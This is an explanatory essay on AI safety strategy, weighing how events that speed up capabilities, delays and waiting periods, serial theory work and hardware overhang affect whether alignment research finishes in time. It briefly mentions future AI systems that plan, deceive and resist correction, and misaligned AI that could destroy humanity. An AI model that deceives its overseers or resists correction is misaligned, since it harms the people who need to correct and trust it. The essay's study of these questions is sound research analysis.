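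The two tests can give opposite answers about the same paper. Suppose the world needs a ratio of 100 to 1, but the rest of the field averages 10 to 1. Without the paper, researchers will have done 200 units by the time AGI arrives. With it, they will have done 210, because the paper adds 20 and takes away 10. The paper narrows the shortfall, but it also raises the average that the remaining research must achieve to close it. If the requirement is 2,000 units, the extra 10 don't help, because both totals fall far short.

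The choice between the tests depends on when the paper could change the outcome, which is only when the world would otherwise finish with almost exactly enough safety work or just too little. Someone who can predict how productive the field will be, but doesn't know how much safety work the threshold requires, should compare the paper with the field's average, because the outcome will be close only if the requirement turns out to be low, near 200. Someone who is confident that the requirement is 2,000, but unsure how productive the field will become, should use Gooen and Shovelain's test, because the outcome will be close only if the rest of the field rises to about 100 to 1. In that case, the field would have produced about 100 units of safety research in the time the paper uses up, and the paper adds only 20.

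Most people are unsure about both, so the right standard is somewhere in between. How high it should be depends mainly on why they think safety research might succeed. If they expect the problem to be easier than it looks, nearly any project with a safety component meets the standard. If they are counting on much better research later, they should be far more reluctant to spend time now.

### Events that cost time

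The rule also gives a break-even point for an event such as a product launch. Suppose *T* years remain until the threshold, and the event removes *d* of them. Researchers would have done *s* × *T* units of safety work. To do as much in the shorter time, they have to raise their yearly output by a fraction *x* such that

*s* × (1 + *x*) × (*T* − *d*) = *s* × *T*,

which gives *x* = *d*/(*T* − *d*). Losing one year out of 20 calls for a 5% increase in safety work, one out of 10 for 11%, and one out of 5 for 25%. People who expect AGI soon should therefore object more strongly to losing a year than people who expect it late, even if they agree about everything else.

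The formula assumes that the increase starts at once and lasts until the threshold, which favours the event. In practice, training newcomers and founding organisations take time. If the increase starts *L* years after the event, it has to be *d*/(*T* − *d* − *L*). With ten years left, one year lost and a two-year delay, the break-even point rises from 11% to 14%. If the extra people stay for only three years, safety work in those years has to be 33% higher. *d* and *x* also have to be measured against the same counterfactual.

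### Why a better ratio may still fail

In the first example, the event raised the safety work done from 100 to 117 units. If the requirement had been 150, the world would have failed with or without the event. To reach that at the faster pace of capabilities, researchers would have needed to do 9 units a year, 80% more than the original 5. Improving the ratio isn't enough for survival, and may have no value at all if safety is all or nothing.

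The value of an improvement therefore depends on how likely the requirement is to fall between the old total and the new one. Someone who thinks the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300 units should conclude that the event raised the chance of success by about 6 percentage points, from 33% to 39%. Someone who is sure that it is above 150 units should see no gain, and may prefer the slower world because it leaves more time for something outside the model to help, such as an international agreement to stop.

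Projects that have an above-average ratio of safety to capabilities may also be too small a part of the field to raise its overall ratio to what the threshold requires. In the example, the world needs 100 units of safety work over 1,000 units of capabilities. If 900 of those units come from commercial work that does nothing for safety, and nobody does pure safety research, the projects behind the other 100 have to produce all 100 units of safety work. That is a ratio of 1, ten times the required average.

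Gooen and Shovelain work out the same problem for an organisation that takes responsibility for getting the safety research done. Its yearly safety research must exceed the friendliness ratio, *f*, times all the capabilities research in the world, including what it leaks itself, minus the safety research others do. If *f* is 10 and the rest of the world does 50 units of capabilities research a year and hardly any safety research, the organisation needs about 500 units of safety research a year, plus 10 for each unit of capabilities research it leaks. They call the numbers in their own example "a bit depressing". They also point out that research only counts as a leak if it reaches whoever builds AGI, so safety groups could share risky results among themselves.

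Gooen and Shovelain's model assumes a sharp cut-off, where whichever kind of research reaches its threshold first determines whether the AI is friendly. One commenter under the post calls this the most controversial assumption, because the model isn't very useful if people have a long time to work with an AGI and correct it as it develops. Another commenter, jessicat, doubts that the two kinds of research are as separate as the model requires. Safety researchers might find a way to turn the safety problem into an ordinary capabilities problem, such as reinforcement learning, after which progress in capabilities would also be progress in safety. The model can represent this as a low safety requirement, but jessicat expects the capabilities needed for a safe system to be more than enough for an unsafe one. Somebody would then have to develop those capabilities in secret, without running the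 unsafe system in the meantime. Someone replied that such secrets would be the most dangerous of all time and would probably not last 20 years.

Even a project with a perfect ratio can do harm. Suppose a team solves a large part of the alignment problem without advancing capabilities, and several companies wrongly conclude that the whole problem is solved. If those companies then cut their other safety work or release systems they would have held back, the world may be worse off. The ratio rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that *s* doesn't depend on what people believe about the progress so far.

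### Ratio, gap and level

One could also look at the gap between capabilities and safety, or at the absolute level of safety, instead of the ratio. These measures can move in opposite directions. If there were 300 safety researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, and the first group doubled while the second grew by half, the ratio would improve from 1:333 to 1:250, but the gap would widen from 99,700 people to 149,400. Safety staffing would have doubled to 600, which may or may not be enough for the work.

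The size of the gap is not a reasonable test of whether safety work is going well, because the safety field is so much smaller than the capabilities field. To keep the gap from widening, the safety field would have had to add 50,000 people, which is 167 times its original size.

Headcounts can at least be subtracted from each other because both are numbers of people, but measures of results usually can't be, because they use different scales. Suppose that safety rises from 100 to 130 on one scale while capabilities rise from 100 to 120 on another. Safety was level with capabilities and is now 10 points ahead. If the capabilities test had awarded twice as many points, capabilities would have risen from 200 to 240, and their lead over safety would have grown from 100 to 110. Whether safety gains or loses ground in points therefore depends on the choice of unit, but the ratio of safety to capabilities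 improves by 8% either way.

The ratio has a weaker version of the same problem. Changing the unit doesn't affect it, but changing where the scale starts or switching to a logarithmic scale does, and AI benchmarks differ in both respects. This is why the same models could look 9% better on the Epoch index and ten times better by METR's time horizon.

A gap between safety and capability is meaningful if both are measured on the same scale, as the safety range and the capability frontier are in Carlsmith's toy model. The hard part is then working out how much extra capability each piece of safety research makes safe to use.

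*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a looser gap, between capability and control, and points out that a constant gap may have been unsafe all along and a widening one may still leave enough margin. Whether control is adequate depends on what AI systems are permitted to do, what could happen as a result, and whether anyone could detect a problem and intervene. The ratio can show whether an event helped, but judging whether the result is good enough means comparing the level of control with the level required, which nobody has an estimate of.

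### If the requirement rises with capability

So far we have assumed that researchers have a fixed amount of safety work to finish before AI capabilities reach a single threshold. But stronger systems may be harder to make safe, and development will probably continue past the threshold.

If the requirement rises in proportion to capability, a ratio of safety to capabilities that is enough at one level is enough at the next, but if it rises faster, no constant ratio is enough forever. Suppose the requirement grows with the square of the distance capabilities have advanced, and is 100 units at a distance of 1,000. In the original example, safety work falls behind at that distance, in year 20. After the event that raised capabilities by 20% and safety by 40%, it falls behind at a distance of 1,167, in year 19.4. The event lets AI become more capable before it becomes unsafe, but also makes it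 unsafe about half a year sooner. That is better for someone who wants to use strong AI safely, perhaps to help with the remaining research, and worse for someone who is waiting for governments to agree on limits.

Under the square rule, safety has to grow faster than capabilities by a definite margin. A 10% advance in total capabilities raises the safety requirement by 21%, and a 35% advance raises it by 82%. If a safety field's accumulated results grew by 50% while capabilities grew by 35%, the field would outpace capabilities but still fall short of the 82% growth it needed.

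### If the rates grow

The rule doesn't require constant rates, but it does require *s* and *c* to grow at the same rate. If both grow by 10% a year, each unit of capabilities still comes with the same amount of safety work, and researchers still complete 100 units by the threshold, though in about 11 years instead of 20. If *c* grows by 10% a year while *s* stays at 5, they complete only 56 units.

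Safety work can grow faster than capabilities and still fall short if it starts too small. Suppose capabilities work starts at 50 units a year and grows by 10% annually, while safety work starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 20%. When AI reaches the threshold, after about 11 years, safety researchers have done only 37 of the 100 units needed. Their yearly output would not reach a tenth of the capabilities rate, the average ratio they needed, until year 18 or 19. If safety work had started at 5 units a year and grown at the same rate, they would have done 184 units by the time AI reached the threshold.

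Lost time also costs more in a growing field, as the earlier example of a field that starts with 100 people showed. If the safety field grows by a factor *G* each year with or without the event, the break-even increase becomes

*x* = (*G*^*T* − *G*^(*T* − *d*)) / (*G*^(*T* − *d*) − 1).

The table compares a field of constant size with one that grows by 20% a year. Each percentage is how much larger the event has to make the field in every remaining year to make up for the time it removes.

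| Years left before the event | One year lost, constant field | One year lost, growing field | Two years lost, constant field | Two years lost, growing field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 39% | 67% | 104% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% | 25% | 57% |
| 20 | 5% | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 30 | 3% | 20% | 7% | 44% |

If the field grows 20% a year, the effect of losing a year never falls below 20%, however distant the threshold, whereas in a field of constant size a lost year hardly matters when the threshold is far away. People with long timelines therefore can't dismiss a lost year as easily as the simpler formula implies, unless they expect the field to stop growing well before the threshold.

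An event that shortens the time left can also make up for the lost time by making the safety field grow faster. If it cuts the time left from ten years to nine, raising the field's growth from 20% to about 25% a year is enough, even without an immediate jump in size. But most of that benefit comes in the last few years, so it depends on the faster growth continuing long after the event and on later researchers contributing as much as earlier ones.

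## Does alignment research need calendar time that extra people cannot replace?

The ratio rule and its break-even calculations treat all researcher-years as interchangeable, as if ten people working for two years get as much done as two people working for ten. If that is right, a larger field can always make up for a shorter timeline. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then worked mainly on alignment theory, argued that this assumption is wrong. He was responding to researchers who say their work is worth doing, even though it speeds up capabilities, because it advances alignment more.

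### Soares's model

Soares supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, because only a tenth of them would do the job properly, and only half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four parts that each take 25 serial years, however many people work on them.

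The four parts can run side by side, so the work takes at least 25 years if all four start today. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has a year to spare. If an event brings AGI two years closer, 24 years remain, and every serial part ends up a year short. Soares calls that a "death sentence", even if the event also gets all 900 person-years of parallelizable work done.

Such an event could easily satisfy the ratio rule. A field of 40 people would do 1,040 person-years of work in 26 years, slightly more than the 1,000 the job requires. If the event doubled the field to 80 people, they would do 1,920 in the 24 years they had left. But only 996 of those would count towards the job, 900 on the parallelizable work and 24 on each of the four serial parts, and hiring more people could not supply the missing four.

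Researchers therefore have to meet two conditions. They still have to complete the total amount of work, *R*, but the time left after the event also has to be at least as long as the longest serial part, *S*:

*T* − *d* ≥ *S*.

Extra people help the field reach *R* but do not reduce *S*. If the time left is shorter than *S*, no increase in the size of the field can make up for the shortfall.

Taken literally, the model implies that lost time matters only if it reduces the time left from just above *S* to just below it. If *S* is 25 years, a field with 40 years left could lose two and still have 13 to spare, and a field with 20 years left would fail anyway. But nobody knows *S*. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 years, 26 years have a 52% chance of being enough and 24 years a 48% chance. Each lost year then lowers the chance of having enough time by 2 percentage points, whether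 AGI is 10 years away or 40. Under the ratio rule, by contrast, losing a year makes little difference to a field of constant size when AGI is far away.

Uncertainty about *S* also means that extra people can again make up for lost time. Suppose newcomers raise the chance of finishing the parallelizable work from 50% to 60%. If that chance is independent of *S*, the overall chance of success rises from 26% to about 29%, despite the two lost years. The event would do harm only if the field had already been likely to finish the parallelizable work. Soares thinks the serial work is the bottleneck, and his conclusion depends on that as much as on serial work existing at all.

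The model also assumes that somebody is already working on every serial part. If one of the four would otherwise not be started for another three years, it would finish in year 28, two years too late. An event that shortens the available time by one year but leads somebody to start that part now would let it finish in year 25, just in time. Newcomers can therefore help by starting a serial part that the field was neglecting, even though they can't shorten it.

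### Why the serial part might be large

Soares's rule of thumb is that research is more parallelizable the closer it stays to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. His clearest example is "AI psychologizing". If researchers had a comprehensible artificial mind and good tools for looking inside it, enough of them working together could figure out what it was thinking. He puts the search for a theory of minds and optimization, and for the right concepts for thinking about them, at the serial end. He places much of today's alignment research in between.

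Soares has two reasons for thinking that theory takes calendar time. Some advances seem to need one person to spend years rebuilding a subject's concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. Others seem to need a new generation, because a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts that its founders have trouble seeing past. Their students learn the technical tools while still young enough to find a different approach. Soares sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. If alignment needs three new generations of researchers, five years will not be enough, however many people join, and he regards even 25 years as optimistic.

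One reader who agreed with him thought new and difficult fields take at least 30 to 40 years to mature, and knew of no case where anyone had sped this up. He counted alignment as 10 to 15 years old, which would leave another 25 to 35 years.

These examples show that some research is serial, but not how much of alignment research is. They come from the most theoretical parts of science, and people remember them because one person or one generation changed a whole field, while steady progress by large groups is less memorable. Soares offers his 25 years as an illustration. Another reader asked whether anyone had tried to estimate the serial share, which shows how little evidence there is.

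Soares is fairly positive about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and optimization are, even though a breakthrough there could help people build AGI. He thinks its progress is much more serial than most alignment work, and he trusts its researchers not to publish dangerous results. In the ratio test, he would count only serial progress as a benefit and weigh it against the calendar time a project uses up. A project that produced 20 units of parallelizable safety work and 1 of capabilities would therefore fail his version of the test, though it would pass most others.

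He also expects the field to have little serial time left once a weak form of AGI exists, "a handful of years if we're lucky". He predicts that several groups will make the same discoveries, publish most of them before they see the danger, and have poor security. He therefore rejects the plan of rushing to that point and doing the alignment research then with a much larger field. Others think that time is more useful once there are capable systems to study.

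### Researchers who do not stack

Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. He says that people with the vision to open up a promising direction start a new one instead of joining an existing one. He sees no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, and he thinks that later arrivals did not speed up either of them. He says that a few close collaborators and good support might double a research leader's speed. He has tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and failed.

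In his simplest version, every leader's approach would take 30 years to succeed. The solution would then arrive 30 years after the first leader began, and leaders who started later would not bring that date forward. He accepts that real approaches take different lengths of time, so adding people brings the expected date forward at least a little.

How much time extra research leaders save depends on how widely the approaches vary in length. If each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, one leader needs 30 years on average. The fastest of four independent leaders needs 18, and the fastest of nine needs 14. Four leaders who could divide the work perfectly would need only seven and a half years. If the approaches take between 25 and 35 years, four independent leaders reduce the average only from 30 years to 27. More leaders also help if some approaches never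 succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and twenty have an 88% chance.

Even if Soares is right that researchers don't stack, a larger field may still finish sooner or be more likely to finish at all. But his argument does rule out assuming that doubling the number of research leaders halves the time they need. His evidence is his own experience with a small number of unusually independent people, who may have gone into alignment because they preferred to work that way. A university department or company laboratory would probably find it easier to get people to work on one programme.

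### Theory and engineering

One reader objected that Soares took all his examples from mathematics and theory, which are more serial than almost any other human activity. Engineering is usually easier to parallelize, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. If alignment is mostly engineering, a rich world frightened of AI could do much of the work in a few years.

The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone finds the framework, a huge number of engineers can work on implementing and improving it. On this view, the wartime comparison applies only to that later stage, because engineers can divide up the work of building a bomb only after physicists have worked out why it should explode.

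The two sides disagree about which stage the field has reached, and the field's growth doesn't settle the question. Interpretability and alignment training account for nearly half of the safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences, and hundreds of groups could hardly have written them if the work couldn't be divided. But the work may have been divisible because researchers chose problems that were ready to work on, whether or not those were the problems that mattered. Some empirical work also includes steps that must be done in order. For example, someone has to find out how to interpret a new kind of model before others can divide up the work of interpreting it.

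Another objection to putting serial theory work first is that parallelizable research may be the only way to find out which theory the field needs. Suppose there are ten possible lines of theory, each taking 25 years, only one of which will turn out to matter, and the field has enough theorists for four. If they start immediately, they have a 40% chance of including the right one. If they wait for three years of experiments that would identify it, they are sure to choose correctly but will finish in year 28. Waiting is clearly better if 30 years are left, but it guarantees failure if only 26 are left, so in that case they should pick four lines and start now. The objection is therefore a good reply to Soares for people with long timelines, but a weak one for people who agree with him about how little time is left.

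### Aligning AI in stages

In Soares's model, researchers must solve the whole problem by a single deadline. Some of his readers think researchers could solve it in stages. Even without a complete theory, researchers might have practical methods that keep AI systems safe up to roughly the current level of capability. They could then use those systems to extend the methods to the next level before anyone reaches it. One reader called this "alignment escape velocity".

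This model replaces one long serial task with many short ones. If a new generation of AI arrives every 24 months and researchers need 18 months to learn how to make it safe, they stay ahead indefinitely. If development speeds up by half, a new generation arrives every 16 months and they fall behind at the first step. In this model, the total time until AGI does not matter in itself. Moving the whole schedule forward by a year does little damage if the intervals between later generations stay the same, but a permanent increase in the pace of development can be fatal.

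Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, similarly argues for capability restraint because people need enough time at each stage of development to make sure that the AI they build next won't destroy humanity. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are too scarce and slow, but he says the amount of time those systems have still matters. He therefore prefers restraint at each new level of capability to one long pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all.

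Whether alignment research can succeed as a craft depends partly on the standard it has to meet. In a 2019 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Christiano says he used to think an AI system had to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had since come to think it could be enough for the system to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they stay informed and can correct its course later. Meeting the higher standard seems to require a theory of human values, which might take generations, whereas researchers could more plausibly meet the lower one by building systems, testing them and fixing what goes wrong.

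Soares would answer that the craft may work on every system up to the one that matters and then fail suddenly, because more capable systems generalize in ways earlier ones did not. If he is right, short serial tasks can't replace the long one. Some readers who disagree expect at least a few years between AI as capable as an ordinary person and AI as capable as the best scientists, which would give the craft time to develop.

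### If safety and capabilities speed up together

In the same interview, Robert Wiblin asks Christiano whether people should be pleased if all AI progress, including safety, went 20% faster. Christiano replies that "it doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective". He thinks it would mostly make everything happen sooner. It would also affect things like how much computing hardware was available and what political changes had happened before powerful AI arrived, but he finds it hard to say whether these effects are good or bad. He thinks the main benefit of faster progress would be to the welfare of people and animals over the next hundred years.

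He had been less sure earlier. In a 2015 conversation, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy, he said that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations, such as using AI against other existential risks, offset this. He was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

Christiano's answer can hold even in Soares's model, if "everything" includes the serial work. A 20% speed-up shortens the time available from 26 years to 21.7, but if it also shortens the serial work from 25 years to 20.8, researchers still finish in time. It is hard to say what would speed up the serial work. More money and more people don't, by definition, but better tools might, or AI systems that can do some of the thinking. So the disagreement is mainly about whether anything that speeds up capabilities by 20% would do the same for the serial work in safety research.

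Christiano agrees that time has some value. He imagines a world with twice as many people working on AI, half of whom really care about its long-term effects. There would be less time to think about alignment, but he considers this a good trade because such a field would probably handle problems better. His argument depends on the attitudes of the people who will build AI, which neither the ratio rule nor Soares's model includes. One of Soares's readers similarly argued that an action's effect on timelines is often small compared with its effect on those attitudes, and asked Soares to quantify the value of a lost year. The reader valued each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence at 0.5 to 1% of the future. Someone replied that this time would probably be negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand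 it.

### Does capabilities research have serial limits too?

Another reader asked whether Soares had the same kind of model for building AGI. If capabilities research also has a long serial part, a safety project that sped up only the parallelizable part would not bring AGI closer. The reader guessed that Soares believes capabilities research has little serial work left, because developers can reach AGI by scaling up and adjusting current methods. Soares's argument depends on this being true, or at least on the serial work for capabilities ending well before the serial work for alignment.

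In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that the usual growth models assume research can be parallelized without bound. In those models, doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers a robot factory brought in, with today's tools, its productivity would not double in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

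He therefore adds a second quantity to the models, *parallelization technology*, which covers the means of dividing research up, coordinating it and putting the results together again. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on a single project. Whichever is scarcer limits progress:

effective research effort = min(research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb).

At least two things limit how much extra researchers and chips can speed up AI research. The first is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each one. The second is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they pursue different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

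Trammell uses this to revise the theory of the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, at an increasing pace. Where the usual models predict an explosion, his revision allows three outcomes, depending on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the explosion happens as predicted. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever. Nobody knows which case applies because, according to Trammell, the question has barely been studied. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when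 the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

He thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually held technology back more than these limits have. If that was also true of AI in 2022, extra investment did speed up capabilities, and saying that the money had nowhere useful to go doesn't answer critics of ChatGPT's release. The recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI labour, suggests that these limits still weren't preventing faster progress by October 2026.

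The limit may matter much more once AI does most of the research, and it then applies to safety as well. Suppose the threshold is ten years away at the old pace when automation gives both fields 100 times as much research labour. Suppose also that progress is proportional to the labour each field can use. If both fields can use all of it, the threshold arrives in about five weeks, and safety researchers still get ten years' worth of work done. If safety research can use only 20 times its old labour, they get two years' worth done. If capabilities research is the field limited to 20 times, the threshold arrives in six months, and safety researchers get 50 years' worth done.

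Soares's account of theory suggests that safety has the lower limit, but AI researchers may differ from the people he had in mind. A chain of reasoning that takes a person 25 years would take two and a half for a system that thought ten times as fast, whereas a training run would still be limited by the available chips. Adding AI researchers should also speed up work more than adding people does. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and results without years of training. At present, though, the copies are too alike. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. If alignment needs somebody to abandon a framing that everyone else accepts, a million copies of one model could all keep that framing. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able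 to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but that will first require research of its own.

### How much time do slowing measures buy?

If safety research lacks calendar time, measures that slow AI down should be valuable, but some gain little time. Two of Anthropic's measures from November 2026 are examples: a six-week delay in pretraining its next model, and an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project ran both through their forecasting model and found that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

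The 14-day wait causes a longer delay if the company keeps it in place throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. The median delay is then about two weeks for AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates the field, and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

The six-week delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. The training run can use improvements found during those weeks, so the new model arrives later but is better. The delay also happens only once, whereas the two-week waiting period applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research two weeks late, which delays the next one, and so on.

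A rough calculation, much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, shows how this adds up. If AI research always runs at the speed that the models of two weeks ago allowed, the extra time needed to reach a milestone is approximately

delay = waiting period × ln(research speed at the milestone ÷ research speed today).

A 14-day wait therefore delays the milestone by 14 days if AI makes research about 2.7 times as fast before the milestone, and by 28 days if it makes research about 7.4 times as fast. The delay is longer when AI would have sped up research more, and correspondingly shorter when the wait begins after most of the speed-up has already happened.

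Amodei recommends a law that initially sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He calls the assumptions generous. The law would have to take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, so that companies could not avoid it by releasing many minor updates. The estimated delays are medians of very wide distributions.

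For a line of theory that takes 25 years, four extra weeks add 0.3% to the time and five extra months add 1.7%, so these measures would help only if the work was going to be very slightly late. They would help more if researchers can align AI in stages. A 90-day wait gives them time to study each new model before it helps to build the next, and that could be a large part of the time they need.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He believes many years of slowdown are necessary, and because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and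 then try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Carlsmith offers a way to decide how long a slowdown would be worthwhile. Safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths and reduce other existential risks, and delay postpones those benefits. He estimates an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and civilization's risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. On these estimates, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one gives more weight to future generations or to people alive today. He thinks delay could easily achieve that reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

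Serial work makes this test harder to apply. If researchers learn something useful every year, the risk falls steadily, and people can stop waiting when it no longer falls fast enough. But suppose the risk stays at 50% until a theory is complete after 25 years, then drops to 10%. The whole wait easily passes Carlsmith's test, because it reduces the risk by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year, but each of the first 24 years fails it on its own. Governments that reviewed such a pause every year would see losses and no benefit, and would probably end it too early. Carlsmith doubts that they could sustain restraint for several decades, because too many countries and companies could develop AI unsafely, new political leaders might withdraw from an agreement, and inspectors would struggle to check whether anyone was secretly improving algorithms.

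## Does alignment research have to wait for capable AI systems?

Soares does not want to leave alignment to the last few years before AGI, because he expects that to be too little time. Other researchers expect to do most of their useful work in those years, because they won't have systems that can plan, deceive and resist correction until then. If they are right, a year spent with weak systems is worth much less than assumed in the earlier calculations, and losing one may do little harm.

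### The access view

On the access view, most useful safety work needs systems that show the failures being studied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for this view, although they oppose racing to AGI. The argument is that researchers need to learn how to align systems with human-level or superhuman abilities, and they often cannot tell whether results from weaker systems will carry over. Capable systems can also do some of the research. If alignment research advances only as fast as AI does, slowing AI down also slows alignment research, so little is gained.

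Christiano's work at OpenAI provides some evidence. In 2017 he and a colleague built a prototype that trained a language model on human feedback, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. He later hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of this follow-up work went badly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He concedes that researchers could have waited for those models and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller ones.

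Nobody disputes that some alignment work has to wait. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) defines "endgame safety" as work that people can do only in the last moments before somebody runs dangerous AI, or afterwards. For example, nobody can check what a bug in a particular line of an AGI's source code would do until that code exists. But he also lists plenty of work that researchers can do now, including 200 projects in interpretability. The access view therefore helps to defend ChatGPT's release only if the later work is worth so much more than the earlier work that the early years hardly count.

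### Time now and time later

In 2023, Christiano estimated that most of the safety community's work at the time was worth a tenth or less of work done close to catastrophe. He also thought that faster progress leads to slower progress later, which partly offsets it. He guessed that if AI looked a year more advanced today, the whole timeline would shrink by only about half a year. Companies would still have to raise money, obtain better chips, train people and build products, and more impressive AI would speed this up by less than a year.

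An event of this kind removes a year at today's level of capability and gives back half a year at higher levels. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the loss and the gain cancel. More generally, if skipping a year of progress shortens the timeline by *f* years, and a later year is worth *v* present years, then

net gain = *v* × (1 − *f*) − 1,

measured in present years. The event breaks even when *v* = 1/(1 − *f*).

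| Timeline shortened by | Later year worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 5 | Worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2.75 | +6.5 |
| 6 months | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +4 |
| 0.8 years | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.95 years | −0.95 | −0.9 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1 year | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the event shortens the timeline by the full year, it doesn't help, however valuable later years are, because no time is regained. If later years are worth ten times as much, the event helps unless it shortens the timeline by more than 0.9 years.

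Christiano's figures of half a year and a factor of ten together give a gain of four present years, yet he thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance. The two figures apply to somewhat different periods. The factor of ten compares present work with work done close to catastrophe, while the half-year is regained at various earlier points, when research is worth more than it is now but perhaps not ten times more. If catastrophically risky AI is very close, the present is already part of the valuable period, and *v* is not much above 1.

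He guessed that faster progress had turned from good to bad around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he thought, AI might have reached its 2023 level in about 2018. Further scaling would then have been slower, because researchers would have used up the easy improvements and already been doing larger training runs, and the world would have had longer to respond. ChatGPT came two years after this turning point, so on his estimate its speed-up did harm, but less than one would estimate by simply counting the lost months. He added that he might well change his mind and decide that good safety work had not really started by 2023 and that faster progress at that point was a benefit.

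Christiano's sum also conflicts with the earlier calculation for a growing safety field, in which an event that shortens the timeline always removes the years when the field would have been largest. The earlier calculation is right if the field grows with time, as people finish their training and organisations mature. But if the field grows because AI becomes more alarming, it will be about the same size at each level of capability whatever the date, and Christiano's sum is right. The growth figures partly support both. Safety papers and policy organisations multiplied after ChatGPT appeared, but specialist technical groups kept forming at their old pace.

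### Overhang

Christiano's half-year depends on overhang, meaning capability that existing hardware or models could support but nobody has yet developed. Suppose companies could afford to spend $10 billion on a training run but spend only $100 million, because nobody has noticed what larger models can do. Once somebody notices, companies can increase spending a hundredfold within a few years, and capabilities jump. If they are already spending $10 billion, a hundredfold increase costs $1 trillion, so progress has to wait for better chips or a much richer industry. Christiano would therefore prefer that the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

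An overhang can also consist of abilities that a model already has but the public doesn't know about. Christiano thinks that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

In OpenAI's early days, people there often gave hardware overhang as a reason to move fast. Christiano, who left the company at the start of 2021, later wrote that the effect seemed real in hindsight. He guessed that it did more good than all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly around 2017. He did not endorse the strategy, because he thought other downsides were larger, such as the safety community having less time to grow. Anyone who makes the overhang argument is also committed to leaving the chip supply alone. When Altman later sought to expand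 chip production, critics replied that a company worried about hardware overhang would do the opposite.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and others at the AI safety company Conjecture objected that nobody can separate closing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They said a small group around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, knew the technique for years before it spread. Once it was public, companies trained models to reason this way and the models improved, so closing that overhang earlier would have sped AI up.

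Christiano answered that the trick caught on as soon as models were capable enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. He also doubted that training models to reason step by step had added much capability. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to do this on a large scale, and it is one of the main explanations for the faster progress of 2025. Miotti and the others were right that the technique was important, but starting earlier might not have produced today's models sooner, since the weaker models of 2020 might have gained little from the technique.

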